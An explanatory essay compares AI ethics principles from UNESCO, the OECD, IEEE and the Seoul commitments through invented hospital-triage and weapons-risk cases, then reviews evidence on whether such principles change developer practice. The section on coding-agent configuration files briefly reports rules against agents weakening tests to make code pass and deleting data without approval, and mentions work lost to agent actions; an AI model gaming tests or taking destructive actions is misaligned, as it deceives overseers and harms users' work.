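| How much harm is acceptable? | None: measures should "preclude" it | Risks that are not "unreasonable" | What remains within "risk tolerances" | Severe risks only below a threshold "deemed intolerable" |
| Who must show what before release? | Whoever chooses AI must show that the choice is "justified" | No set proof, but AI actors are "accountable" and manage risks at every phase | Creators and operators provide "evidence" that the system works, with no set deadline | The company judges that remaining risks "would stay below the thresholds" |
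| What if the probability is unknown? | A "possible" harm is enough to require measures | No rule | No rule, though measurements should account for "sampling error" | "Model capabilities" can define the threshold instead |
| Which harms count? | "Any harm" to people, rights, society or nature | Safety and security risks, bias and violations of rights | Misuse and injury, but also lost "well-being" | "Severe risks" from the most capable models |
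| What prevails in a conflict? | A "contextual assessment", within human rights | Nothing fixed: read the principles "as a whole" | Benefit to people "within human rights", and ahead of profit | The threshold, if necessary by a decision "not to develop or deploy" |

Which position is strictest depends on the system, so the columns aren't ordered from lenient to strict. The companies in Seoul promised to stop altogether in some circumstances, which is stricter than anything in the OECD's Recommendation, but their promise covers only severe risks from a few very capable models. UNESCO covers almost every harm but leaves conflicts to judgment in each situation. Two invented cases show how the strictest position changes.

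### Case A: a hospital triage model

A hospital's nurses decide how urgently each arriving patient needs a doctor. Among 10,000 patients, they miss 100 emergencies, leaving seriously ill people to wait when it isn't safe. The hospital tests a model that would take over this task, and it misses only 60. But among the 1,000 patients who belong to an ethnic minority, the model misses more emergencies than the nurses do.

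| Group | Patients | Missed by nurses | Missed by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 9,000 | 90 (1%) | 45 (0.5%) |
| Minority | 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 15 (1.5%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 60 (0.6%) |

The nurses miss the same share of patients in both groups, but the model misses three times as large a share in the minority as in the majority.

Under UNESCO's Recommendation, the hospital would work through these steps:

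1. **Check the aim.** Missing fewer emergencies is clearly legitimate. UNESCO also asks states to try to use effective AI to improve health and protect the right to life, so keeping the present system isn't automatically the safe choice.
2. **Check the evidence.** AI for health care should be medically proven, and a research ethics committee should review it before clinical use where necessary. Patients or staff should join the development team as experts.
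3. **Keep a person in charge.** The order of treatment can be a matter of life and death, so a human being must make the final decision. A model that replaces the nurses completely fails here.
4. **Deal with the possible harm.** The test has revealed one, to the minority, so the hospital needs measures to preclude it.
5. **Check for discrimination.** The hospital has to safeguard "non-discrimination of any kind", and a smaller total of missed emergencies doesn't excuse a violation of human rights.

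The hospital can't introduce the model as it stands. If the developer narrows the gap but can't close it, the answer is less clear, because UNESCO's clauses on bias vary in strictness. In its chapter on health, UNESCO asks only for oversight to "minimize and mitigate" bias. A hospital with a small remaining gap could meet that standard and still fail to preclude harm.

The European expert group's version of "do no harm" adds a reason to look closely at who suffers from the errors. In the passage quoted on the reference page *Prevention of harm*, the group asks that vulnerable people, who surely include emergency patients, receive greater attention and be included in development and deployment.

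The OECD's safety principle supports using the model, because missed emergencies fall by 40 percent and most people would call the remaining risk reasonable. Its human rights principle opposes using it, because that principle includes non-discrimination and equality without an exception for useful systems. The hospital must follow both. A manager who started from safety might introduce the model while engineers worked on the gap, but one who started from equality would wait. Both could cite the same document. The OECD's ranking by severity at least puts the gap near the top of the list of problems to fix, because death is irreversible.

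IEEE would first call for better evidence. The developer should report how uncertain the results are and tell the hospital how to respond to them. It should also tell patients what the nurses' role is and let nurses override the model. Since IEEE places human benefit within human rights, the 45 emergencies that the model catches in the majority don't justify discrimination against the minority. Its well-being principle would also lead the hospital to check for slower effects, such as minority patients losing trust and coming in later. IEEE does not specify how small the gap must be.

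The Seoul commitments don't apply, because they cover "highly capable general-purpose" systems and a triage model does one job. The hospital could still borrow their method of setting a threshold before testing, and decide that no group's rate of missed emergencies may rise above the current 1 percent. The model would then fail, but under the hospital's own threshold rather than one the companies agreed to.

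The three positions that do apply agree on a good deal. All of them call for testing, for people who can overrule the model and for work on the gap. A change in the design might satisfy them all: the model may move a patient up the queue but never down. An emergency then goes unnoticed only if the nurse and the model both miss it. That can happen at most 45 times in the majority and 10 times in the minority, so the total is at most

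45 + 10 = 55

This is better than the model alone, and neither group is worse off than before. But it requires the nurses to stay as careful as they were and the department to cope with the extra alarms. If it works, UNESCO's rule that no process may exceed what is necessary becomes a strong reason to reject the original plan, because the hospital can get the benefit without the additional harm.

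The positions give different answers only if the extra alarms overwhelm the department and the hospital has to choose between the nurses and the model. Read strictly, UNESCO's "preclude" rules out the model, so the hospital would miss 40 more emergencies than it would with the model. The OECD's "unreasonable" could allow it. Even the human rights clauses may not settle the question, because courts often ask whether a difference in effect has an objective justification, and the hospital could offer one.

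### Case B: a general-purpose model that might help a mass killer

A company has built a model that can speed up medical research, teach children and do a lot of office work, but might also help someone make a weapon that kills many thousands of people. Experts' estimates of that risk differ so much that weighing benefits against harms gives opposite answers depending on whose estimate is used, as in the earlier example of the risky release.

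Up to a point, the company would do much the same under all four positions, starting with testing. UNESCO wants broad testing before release for systems that may threaten human rights. The OECD's safety principle covers foreseeable misuse, and its due diligence guidance includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among its examples of high-risk uses. IEEE expects creators to know the methods of misuse. The companies in Seoul promised to assess risks before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training, and the UK government's announcement gives misuse by "bad actors" as an example of what they would measure.

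The company would then add safeguards, such as filters on dangerous answers, checks on who uses the model and protection for its weights. None of the four documents would support releasing the model without these safeguards.

Suppose the safeguards work fairly well, but testers with little training still get some useful help. Nobody can say how much this raises the chance of an attack. The company must decide whether to release the model, and the four documents no longer lead to the same answer.

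**Do no harm.** Mass killing is a possible harm, so the company should preclude it, which taken literally means not releasing the model. UNESCO's other clauses are less useful because they are mainly about particular uses of AI. The company is supposed to show that its method suits "a given legitimate aim", but a general-purpose model serves thousands of aims. The clause on human determination is meant for decisions that people might otherwise leave to AI, but a terrorist who follows a model's instructions is still a human making the decision.

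UNESCO does have a rule for missing evidence. In paragraph 86 it calls for evidence that an application will have the intended effect, or that its safeguards help to justify its use. If nobody can provide this, "the precautionary principle must be favoured". That would be a good reason to hold the model back, but the paragraph is in the chapter on the environment, so a company that wanted to release the model could fairly say that UNESCO did not write the rule for weapons.

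**Reasonable risk.** The company has to decide whether the risk is unreasonable without knowing how large it is. The due diligence guidance doesn't settle this, because the OECD tells companies to set their own "risk-tolerance thresholds". According to the OECD's glossary, a separate OECD expert group is working on defining an AI hazard as something that "could plausibly lead to" harm. The model would probably meet that definition, which doesn't require a numerical estimate of the risk, but meeting it wouldn't oblige the company to stop. The company could therefore release the model if it honestly thought its safeguards were good enough.

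How the company releases the model determines whether it can satisfy the OECD's clause on overriding or decommissioning systems. This is easy if the model runs only on servers the company controls, but impossible once the weights are on thousands of other people's computers. The clause applies only "as appropriate", but it seems clearly appropriate here.

**Well-being by design.** Read literally, IEEE's principle on misuse would rule out release while any dangerous help remains, but the company may already have done enough to meet the milder recommendation. IEEE's success criterion seems to favour release, because surveys could show people learning more and receiving better care every month but wouldn't detect an attack that hadn't happened yet. The chapter on artificial general intelligence might have dealt with this problem, but IEEE left it and two other chapters out of the 2019 edition.

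**Preventive safety.** The company compares the test results with a threshold it has already set. If no safeguard can keep the risk below that threshold, the Seoul commitments rule out deployment, however large the benefits. The company doesn't need to know the probability of an attack if it defined the threshold by what the model can do.

This is the clearest procedure of the four, but its result depends on who set the threshold. Suppose untrained people complete a harmless practice task three times as often with the model as without it. A company whose threshold is a doubling would stop, while one whose threshold is a fourfold increase would release the same model. Nothing in the commitments prevents a company from choosing the higher threshold because it expects large benefits.

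Governments noticed the lack of shared thresholds early. At the Seoul summit, 27 nations agreed to develop them, including thresholds for AI help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The Paris Call of November 2026 still did not include any shared thresholds.

### Conflicts without a fixed order

At some point in both cases, one principle favours going ahead and another favours waiting. Neither UNESCO nor the OECD ranks its principles in a fixed order to settle such conflicts.

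UNESCO at least provides a procedure. Paragraph 11 requires an assessment of each situation that respects proportionality and human rights. The OECD only instructs readers to consider the principles "as a whole". This could mean that a company may not sacrifice one principle to another, or that it may accept a weaker result on one principle for a stronger result overall.

Sets of principles often don't rank their principles. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) points out that the four medical principles have no ranking, even with explicability added.

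Conflicts also arise in routine work. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, gives the example of audit logs, which improve accountability but create a risk to privacy. Similarly, the triage hospital must record which patients belong to the minority to find out whether the model fails them, and some patients may not want that recorded. The framework's trainees must say which requirement matters most in the context and defend the trade-off, but they don't have to remove every tension.

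#### What a fixed order would do

*Formal Raising* (2026), a proposal for ethical rules that a computer can check, ranks its rules in a fixed order, which would make decisions more predictable. In its example, an attacker asks for a person's location. Telling the truth would violate the rule that protects life, which ranks above the rule on truthfulness, so the system lies. The record still shows that lying broke a rule. If two options violate the rules in exactly the same way at every level, the system reports that it can't decide, and it may then ask a person.

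A hospital that ranks its principles in a fixed order must still decide how to apply them to the triage model. Suppose it ranks "avoid missed emergencies" first and "treat groups equally" second. If it counts missed emergencies, it chooses the model, which misses 60 while the nurses miss 100, and never uses the second rule. If it asks only whether each option breaks the first rule, both do, and it chooses the nurses on the second. If it puts equality first, it chooses the nurses even over a model that misses nobody in the majority. That last result is hard to accept, and it is a good reason for UNESCO and the OECD not to rank their principles rigidly. Without a rigid ranking, however, two careful hospitals may reach different decisions.

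IEEE and the European expert group take a middle position by exempting some things from trade-offs. According to the summary *European Commission’s Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), the group held that certain rights, such as human dignity, "cannot be subject to a balancing exercise". This rules out some options, such as a triage model that gives patients low priority because of their ethnicity. It doesn't decide case A, where people with equal dignity may die under either option.

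#### Making a principle specific

Another approach is to settle as much as possible before a conflict arises. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a framework for AI that interacts with people in a humanlike way, accepts the objection that principles alone allow inconsistent readings. It proposes specification, which means narrowing a principle until it gives definite requirements for one setting. This takes judgment, because nobody can deduce those requirements from the principle.

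The wording of a fairness requirement determines which models it allows. A hospital might require that the model miss the same share of patients in every group. A developer could meet that rule by making the model worse for the majority. If the model missed 1.5 percent of each group, it would miss 135 majority patients and 15 minority patients, a total of 150, which is 50 percent more than the nurses miss. A rule that no group may do worse than it does now would forbid this. It would also reject the original model, but it would allow the version that can only move patients up the queue.

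### Facts, values and wording

These disagreements differ in kind. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) call for a shared vocabulary that separates disputes about evidence from conflicts of values. Differences in wording should be a separate category, because people can waste a lot of effort on them.

Whether the triage model harms minority patients at all is a question of fact, and the test doesn't answer it very well. If the two results come from separate groups of patients, chance alone would typically move the difference by about

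√(10 + 15) = 5

which is exactly the size of the increase. The fall in the total from 100 to 60 is much firmer, at more than three times the typical chance variation. To confirm an increase from 1 to 1.5 percent, the rule of thumb from the care robot example gives about 7,900 minority patients with the model and as many without it. The hospital could need fewer if the nurses and the model assessed the same people. Until then, it has to decide who bears the doubt, and that is no longer a question of fact.

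If a larger trial confirms the numbers, whether 45 fewer missed emergencies in the majority can justify five more in the minority will be a question of values that more data won't settle. The best available solution is for people who are answerable for the decision to make it after consulting minority patients and publishing their reasons. Those patients' views should carry particular weight because they would bear the additional risk. A design that harms neither group would be better than either answer.

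The difference between "preclude" and "unreasonable" may be partly one of wording rather than values. UNESCO and the OECD could be asked whether a hospital may use a system that, after every feasible safeguard, still wrongly delays one patient in a million. If both said yes, they would disagree much less than their texts suggest, but a no from UNESCO would mean the disagreement is real. Published interpretations with worked examples would show how each would answer. They would also need to make clear whether "harm" means every emergency the model misses or only those the nurses would have caught.

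The OECD's glossary shows that "risk" has several meanings. The OECD's guidelines for multinational companies define it as the likelihood of adverse impacts on people, the environment and society. The EU's AI Act defines it as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. NIST, the US standards agency, follows the international standard ISO 31000, under which consequences can be positive as well as negative. A hospital's risk assessment could therefore include the 45 additional emergencies caught if it used NIST's framework, but would list only the harms if it used the OECD's definition. The difference is purely one of wording, and hospitals could avoid confusion by reporting benefits and harms separately.

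The unknown probability in case B raises questions of both fact and value. Controlled trials can measure how much the model helps people without training, but not how many people would try to use that help for mass murder, and experience would answer that only when it was too late. The remaining question is whether the company must show that the model is safe enough or somebody else must show that it isn't. Legislatures could assign that burden of proof, and shared thresholds would at least stop each company from assigning it for itself. People who care equally about human life can still disagree about who should bear it, because some worry more about an attack and others about the patients who would wait longer for a cure.

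The disagreement over which harms count is mostly about scope. The Seoul commitments concentrate on severe risks, but the companies also promised to prioritise research on societal risks and to help users recognise AI-generated images and sound. A developer can follow both these commitments and UNESCO's text. Values matter when resources are short, because a company with ten testers has to decide how many will check for bias and how many will check whether the model helps with weapons. Publishing the numbers would make that choice visible, although it wouldn't show which choice is right.

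### Research on ethics and research on safety

The two cases resemble a division among researchers. AI ethics researchers have mostly studied injustice and harms that people already suffer, as in case A, while AI safety researchers have mostly tried to anticipate what increasingly capable systems might do, as in case B. If these ways of thinking about harm were incompatible, the two fields would probably have few problems in common and consistently reject each other's concerns.

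Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined 3,555 papers available by July 2025. They took 1,775 from the two main conferences on AI ethics and gathered 1,780 on AI safety from an existing collection and the work of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model then scored all the papers except 19 that had no full text online, rating each from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement measures how seriously a paper discusses the other field's views, and integration measures how far it combines the two fields' concerns.

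| Type of paper | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60 percent of the safety papers never refer to the other field. Few are openly hostile to it (1.5 percent of ethics papers and 0.3 percent of safety papers). Some of the hostile ethics papers argue that attention to future threats obscures harm that AI already causes.

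Yet the fields work on many of the same problems, including systems that nobody can explain, misleading benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. Both also study how to learn people's values and build them into AI. Among the 163 papers outside the large disengaged group, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recorded 1,254 stances on particular risks and remedies. About 71 percent endorsed the point, 26 percent accepted it with conditions, and just over 1 percent contested it. This is encouraging, but the endorsements include papers backing risks from their own field's agenda, so they don't show that each side accepts the other's priorities.

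The 95.4 percent also needs careful reading. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but a low score doesn't show that a paper's silence is deliberate. A paper on how image classifiers perform in fog would score low because it has no reason to mention ethics. The number of bridging papers is uncertain too. The researchers checked a random 100 of the disengaged papers by hand. Even if all 100 had been classified correctly, up to 3 percent of the group could still be misclassified. That is about 100 papers, more than the 59 bridging papers they found.

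The researchers' agreement with the language model was only moderate at first, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the later figures are not an independent check.

The study is better evidence about shared problems than about shared values, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh set aside cases where the two fields' goals might exclude each other and did not try to reconcile the philosophies behind them. They also found that none of the 59 bridging papers dealt with making systems robust against attack, while a fifth of the disengaged papers did. A company facing case B would need that kind of work, because its safeguards must withstand people trying to get around them.

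They recommend studying how safeguards from the two fields interfere with each other, and cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups. A similar problem could arise in Case B if the company lets only researchers at recognised institutions ask detailed questions about viruses. This check may keep out some criminals, but it may also exclude a small public laboratory in a poor country, which would conflict with UNESCO's aim of making the benefits of AI available to all. Ethics researchers can study whom the check excludes, and safety researchers can test whether a determined attacker can get past it. The company needs both results before it decides whether to keep the check.

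## Whether adopting principles changes what developers do

A company can endorse any of these documents and still build its products exactly as before. Suppose a lender adopts a fairness principle and reports that it tests its credit software for bias every year. The software may go on rejecting qualified applicants from one ethnic group more often than others. Debates about whether principles work often confuse three measures:

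- **Having a policy:** the lender has adopted the principle.
- **Reporting a practice:** the lender says that it tests for bias.
- **Reducing harm:** fewer qualified people are refused a loan.

The lender's policy is on its website, and its practice may be described in its annual report. To measure the harm, a researcher has to find out which rejected applicants would have repaid, and even the lender may not know. Most research therefore examines only policies and reports. Neither reliably shows that there is less harm, because a lender can test carelessly or ignore the results of a careful test.

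### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

Mittelstadt expected principles to change little by themselves. His 2019 paper names four things that help principles work in medicine and that AI development lacked:

1. **Shared aims.** A doctor and a patient both want the patient to get better. The developer of credit software works for an employer that answers to its shareholders. The loan applicant isn't even the customer.
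2. **Professional norms.** Medicine has spent centuries working out what makes a good doctor, and students learn this as part of their training. AI developers come from many fields, need no common training and rarely meet the people their work affects.
3. **Proven methods.** Hospitals have ethics committees, review boards and a large stock of past cases to help them get from "do no harm" to a decision about one patient. Developers had few tested ways of getting from "be fair" to a change in the code.
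4. **Accountability.** A doctor who ignores the profession's standards can lose the right to practise. A developer who ignores an employer's AI principles usually risks nothing of the kind.

His remedies included licensing the developers of high-risk systems and paying more attention to the ethics of whole organisations, since individual engineers rarely decide what a company builds.

Seven years later, the third condition has changed the most. Morley and colleagues cited a 2019 survey in which 79 percent of tech workers wanted practical resources to help with ethical questions. IEEE, UNESCO and the OECD have since published detailed procedures, though there is still little evidence that these prevent harm. Accountability has grown in the European Union, where a large company that breaks one of the AI Act's bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever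 is higher. But the Act's main duties for high-risk systems haven't taken effect. Developers still need no licence, and most work for companies whose customers aren't the people their systems put at risk.

Mittelstadt's analogy between AI and medicine gives good reasons to expect principles to have less effect in AI, but it can't show how much less.

### The indirect route through law and contracts

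Defenders of principles can reply that a principle can work even if no engineer reads it. Experts or governments agree on the wording, and officials or standards committees turn it into requirements. A legislature or a large customer then makes these compulsory, and developers comply because ignoring them would cost money. For example, a hospital's contract for a triage model could limit missed emergencies in each ethnic group and let the hospital withhold payment if the model exceeds the limit.

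There is good evidence that principles shape regulations and codes of conduct, which are early steps toward changing what developers do. The Belmont principles led to new US research regulations within two years, and the European expert group's guidelines contributed to the AI Act. The G7 used the OECD's phrase "unreasonable risks" in its code of conduct for advanced AI, then asked the OECD to build a reporting system for that code.

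The last step is much less certain. Nobody knows whether the EU would have passed a similar law without the guidelines, since it already regulated the safety of many products. Principles can also delay a law if legislators accept a company's promises as a substitute. And an organisation can adopt principles without changing its practice. Morley and colleagues use the term "ethics bluewashing" for misleading claims or superficial measures that make an organisation look more ethical than it is. They also warn of "ethics shopping", in which an organisation picks whichever principles justify what it already does.

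The OECD measures part of the indirect route with its OECD.AI Index. *Inside AI risk management* (OECD, 2026) describes the index as an assessment of countries' progress in implementing the OECD Recommendation. It measures what governments do, so a high score can't show that developers in a country behave better or that fewer people there suffer harm. Because half of the Recommendation is about government policy, such as research funding, a country could make progress in implementing it while doing little about safety.

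Mittelstadt and his critics disagree less than it seems, because he argued that principles *alone* can't guarantee ethical AI, and the indirect route depends on adding the accountability he found missing. Still, the reply shows that a principle can be useful even if it never changes an individual developer's mind.

### Experiments on codes of ethics

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested whether the code of the ACM, a large professional association for people in computing, changes individuals' decisions. They gave 11 short stories about ethical dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, and told some of them to consider the code. The decisions of those participants did not differ noticeably from those of a control group.

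The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. If the 168 participants were split evenly, each group had 84 people. For a yes-or-no question on which opinion is evenly divided, the smallest difference that such a study would reliably detect is about

√(16 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 84) ≈ 0.22

or 22 percentage points. Combining the answers to all 11 stories would improve on this, but a code that changed one decision in twenty could still go unnoticed. The participants also only said what they would do, so the experiment reaches none of the three measures directly. It is best evidence against the hope that a reminder to consult a code is enough.

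Nobody seems to have published a direct replication with developers, but psychologists have tested a related idea on a much larger scale, with a task that gave people a real opportunity to cheat. A 2008 experiment found that people cheated less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments. Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) coordinated a replication across many laboratories, with 4,674 people in the main analysis. Those who recalled the commandments cheated no less than those who recalled books they had read.

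Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño's *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (2010) combined three decades of research on unethical decisions at work. After controlling for other features of an organisation, it found that simply having a code made no detectable difference. Unethical choices were less common, however, where codes were enforced. Much of the research is correlational, so companies that enforce their codes may simply be better run. The finding still fits Mittelstadt's view that accountability matters more than the text.

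### What companies reported under the Hiroshima framework

Companies that follow the G7's Hiroshima code can publish a report on how they do so. The OECD launched this voluntary reporting framework in February 2025 and received 25 reports that year. It introduced a simpler version 2.0 in late May 2026. The first batch under the new version contains 31 reports, submitted between June and September. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft took part, as did the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school.

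The number of reports published so far is a small test of whether organisations keep a promise. When version 2.0 came out, more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete a report, according to the OECD. By 19 November, the OECD had published 35 reports, so at least 16 of the organisations that pledged did not yet have one published. They still have time, because the OECD will include reports it receives by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis. The OECD also encourages annual updates, and 16 of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had reported again. Amazon and SoftBank were among the nine that had not.

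The most detailed results so far concern AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks by using tools such as email or a company's files. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, an article of 1 December 2026 that gives its writers' own views, counts what the 31 organisations described:

| What the organisation reports | Number |
|---|---|
| It builds or deploys AI agents | 26 |
| It has specific practices for identifying risks from agents | 20 |
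| Its risk management covers agents throughout a system's life | 16 |
| It assesses the whole system, including tools, data and memory | 8 |

The last row matters because much of the danger from an agent depends on its surroundings. A mistake that would produce a wrong answer in a chat could delete a customer's records if the model has access to them. One very small company assesses each tool partly by "what it could do without human action". Eighteen of the 26 organisations with agents don't describe an assessment this broad, though some may carry one out without mentioning it.

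All of these figures describe reported practice. The OECD doesn't review or verify the reports before publishing them, and taking part doesn't certify that an organisation follows the code.

Outside reviewers found the first round hard to check. For *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026), Bogen, Kerry and colleagues read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, surveyed the AI community and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework. Most organisations did not clearly distinguish what they already did from what they planned or were trying out. They described red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, but rarely gave error rates or other results. The reports were difficult to compare because they ran from 9 to 60 pages, and some covered particular models while others covered company-wide policy.

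Some large developers mainly referred readers to other sources. Anthropic (2025), for example, responded to a question about how it defined and classified risks by pointing to a section of its website. That section may answer the question well, but the company can change it later, and readers then can't use the report to see how the company's practice has developed.

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* partly addresses this. Several questions now combine tick boxes with written answers, so the OECD can count how many organisations report a practice. But ticking a box takes even less evidence than writing a paragraph. The framework also invites organisations to describe where their systems "could, in your assessment, pose unreasonable or intolerable risk". "Unreasonable" is the OECD's word for an unacceptable risk and "intolerable" is the Seoul commitments'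 word, and each company judges for itself whether its systems meet either description.

Reporting may still change what companies do. The *Reporting Framework* page of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications says that participants in the first round reported several internal benefits. Bogen and colleagues explain that answering the questions could help because a company has to find out who is responsible for what, and may discover that nobody is. This benefit is plausible, but the evidence comes from organisations that volunteered, with no comparison group. Bogen and colleagues also suggest that governments and large customers should consider the reports when they choose suppliers, which would give companies a stronger reason to write good ones.

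### Model cards and ethical requirements

A model card is a short document that developers publish with an AI model to explain what the model is for, how well it works and where it fails. Cards cover particular models, so they can be more specific than a company-wide report.

*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ethical guidelines with what developers write in model cards. It compiled 43 requirements from 26 guidelines, three documentation frameworks, three earlier studies and ten cards. Examples include explaining how the developer tested for bias and naming who is liable. Five of the cards came from a group that the earlier studies had praised. The other five belonged to models trending in early 2025 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

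Even taken together, the ten cards met only about a third of the requirements:

| Theme | Requirements | Met by at least one card |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability, including safety and audits | 12 | 5 |
| Transparency | 12 | 6 |
| Empowerment, including consent and liability | 10 | 1 |
| Beneficence, including fairness and the environment | 9 | 3 |
| Total | 43 | 15 |

One of the 15 requirements is only to refer readers to other documents, which all ten cards did. All ten also described the quality of the data, training or results. None met any of the four requirements on fairness, and the only entry under empowerment was one card's contact details for its developers. By comparison, the European expert group's assessment list alone contains 34 of the 43 requirements. Puhlfürß and colleagues suggest that developers may see the cards as marketing, which would explain why capabilities get much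 more space than limitations.

The study measures only reported practice. A developer may have tested for bias without mentioning it in the card, or may have reported it in a linked document. Some requirements also fit a finished product better than a model. The company that builds a chatbot, for example, is usually the one that must tell users they are talking to an AI. Ten cards are too few for precise percentages, and one researcher did most of the classification. But half the cards came from a group that others had singled out for praise, so the average card is probably no better than these.

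### Instructions to coding agents

Developers now also write configuration files with rules for the AI coding agents that do much of the programming. An agent reads these files before or during its work. A principle written into them would be much closer to everyday development than one on a company's website.

Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics by Configuration*, collected 40,079 such files from 8,893 public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Two language models classified each section of each file under Australia's eight AI ethics principles, and researchers checked samples by hand. They found at least one matching statement in 39.4 percent of the files and 61.5 percent of the projects. The checks suggest that about 15 percent of the flagged files were false alarms and that the models missed about 11 percent of the relevant ones. Correcting for both gives

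39.4% × 0.85 ÷ 0.89 ≈ 38%

so the errors nearly cancel out. The principles appeared very unevenly:

| Principle | Share of files | Example of an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 20.6% | Get a person's approval before deleting anything |
| Transparency and explainability | 16.0% | Report failures and skipped steps |
| Privacy and security | 15.1% | Keep passwords out of code and logs |
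| Reliability and safety | 14.4% | Don't weaken a test to make the code pass |
| Fairness | 5.6% | Make the program usable with a screen reader |
| Contestability | 1.2% | Point out judgement calls so that the user can overrule them |
| Human-centred values | 1.2% | Keep the user's own style when editing |
| Human, social and environmental wellbeing | 0.6% | Limit the extra work for volunteers who maintain the project |

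Developers write concrete instructions that correspond to the principles, at least where the matter is easy to turn into a rule. This is some evidence against the complaint that principles are too abstract to act on.

But the rules are narrower than the principles. Gao and colleagues closely read 93 files on fairness and found none about discrimination or bias, the main concern of most fairness principles. The true share of fairness files that address either could still be as high as about 3 percent. Of 95 files on accountability, 57 required a person's approval before the agent acted, but only 15 required anyone to review the result. Approval alone may not catch mistakes, since a programmer can approve a change without noticing that it is faulty.

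The rules also protect mainly the people closest to the work. Of the samples the researchers analysed, 57 percent mentioned developers, maintainers or other members of the project's community, while 20 percent mentioned the software's end users or society. Developers gave opposite instructions about crediting AI for its contributions. In six of the 15 files that covered this, they told the agent to leave out or remove any sign that AI had been involved.

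The study gives evidence on the first measure, whether developers have a policy, although the policy is for a machine. Nobody tested whether the agents followed it. Most of the statements are ordinary text, which an agent may overlook or other text it reads may override. Developers can also block an action automatically with settings and small programs called hooks, but such structured files made up only 1.4 percent of the files with ethical content. That figure may be too low, because the classifiers could have missed rules written as code.

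It is also unclear whether the principles influenced the rules. Gao and colleagues matched statements to principles by their content and did not ask why developers wrote them. Programmers kept passwords out of shared code long before Australia published its principles in 2019. One settings file blocks a command that discards work because such losses had happened "multiple times". The developer seems to have written that rule in response to the losses, and would probably have done so without a government principle on reliability.

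### Pledges under pressure

A principle is better tested when it becomes hard to keep. Google's 2018 AI principles listed applications that the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. In their explanation, Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, cited a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead it.

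Google's current principles still call for human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, and they commit the company to developing AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. The 2018 text had a similar test for systems with a material risk of harm, but its list also excluded some uses whatever their benefits. In terms of the four positions, Google dropped the part that resembled "do no harm", which was also the easiest part for an outsider to check, and kept the part that resembled reasonable risk.

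Google withdrew the pledge when competition increased, which could mean that the pledge never meant much. It could equally mean that the list had restricted what Google could do, since companies have little reason to delete a promise that doesn't limit them. Google hasn't published which contracts it turned down because of the list, and without that information we can't tell which reading is right.

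The best-known case is limited evidence on whether principles change what developers do. In 2018, after thousands of its employees had protested, Google told staff that it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. It published its AI principles about a week later, so the protest explains both the decision and the principles. The Pentagon continued Maven with other companies, so even a real change in Google's practice may not have reduced any harm.

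In 2026, Anthropic similarly dropped its promise to pause at a capability threshold. Both companies gave competition as a reason, and both replaced a fixed limit with their own judgement. These two cases suggest, but don't establish, that a company's strictest promises are the ones it is most likely to drop if nobody else can enforce them.

### Scoring companies on their commitments

Companies can also fail to keep promises they haven't withdrawn. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023, based on what each had publicly disclosed. The companies averaged only about half of the available points, though the highest scorer, OpenAI, got 83 percent. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17 percent, and 11 companies got zero.

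A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence. A company may have excellent security and say little about it, partly to avoid helping thieves. The scores therefore measure reported practice, and they are least informative where companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy.

The latest broad assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026), grades companies from A+ to F in six domains. Anthropic again earned the highest overall grade and came first in five domains. OpenAI led the sixth, risk assessment, partly because it ran a broader set of evaluations. Google DeepMind was the only other company in the top group.

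Outside graders are an improvement on companies grading themselves, but the index only partly measures whether companies keep their promises. The graders counted Anthropic's relatively well-established safety framework in its favour five months after the company had removed the promise to pause. That is reasonable if they are comparing companies' current frameworks. Checking whether a company keeps its word would require comparing its conduct with the version of its framework in force at the time.

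The Future of Life Institute also sent companies a survey with 34 questions. Sixteen are about whistleblowing policies, nine about safety practices, frameworks and teams, six about outside testing before release, and three about the use of models inside the company. Good answers show that a company has policies and reports practices that could prevent harm. Running more evaluations can also raise a company's grade, but it makes models safer only if the company acts on the results. The institute is not a neutral observer, since it helped produce the Asilomar principles and campaigns for stricter limits on AI.

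### How to test for less harm

None of this research measures whether principles reduce harm. The most direct test would be a randomised trial that counts harms, and coding agents are a good place to start because their mistakes are frequent and easy to record.

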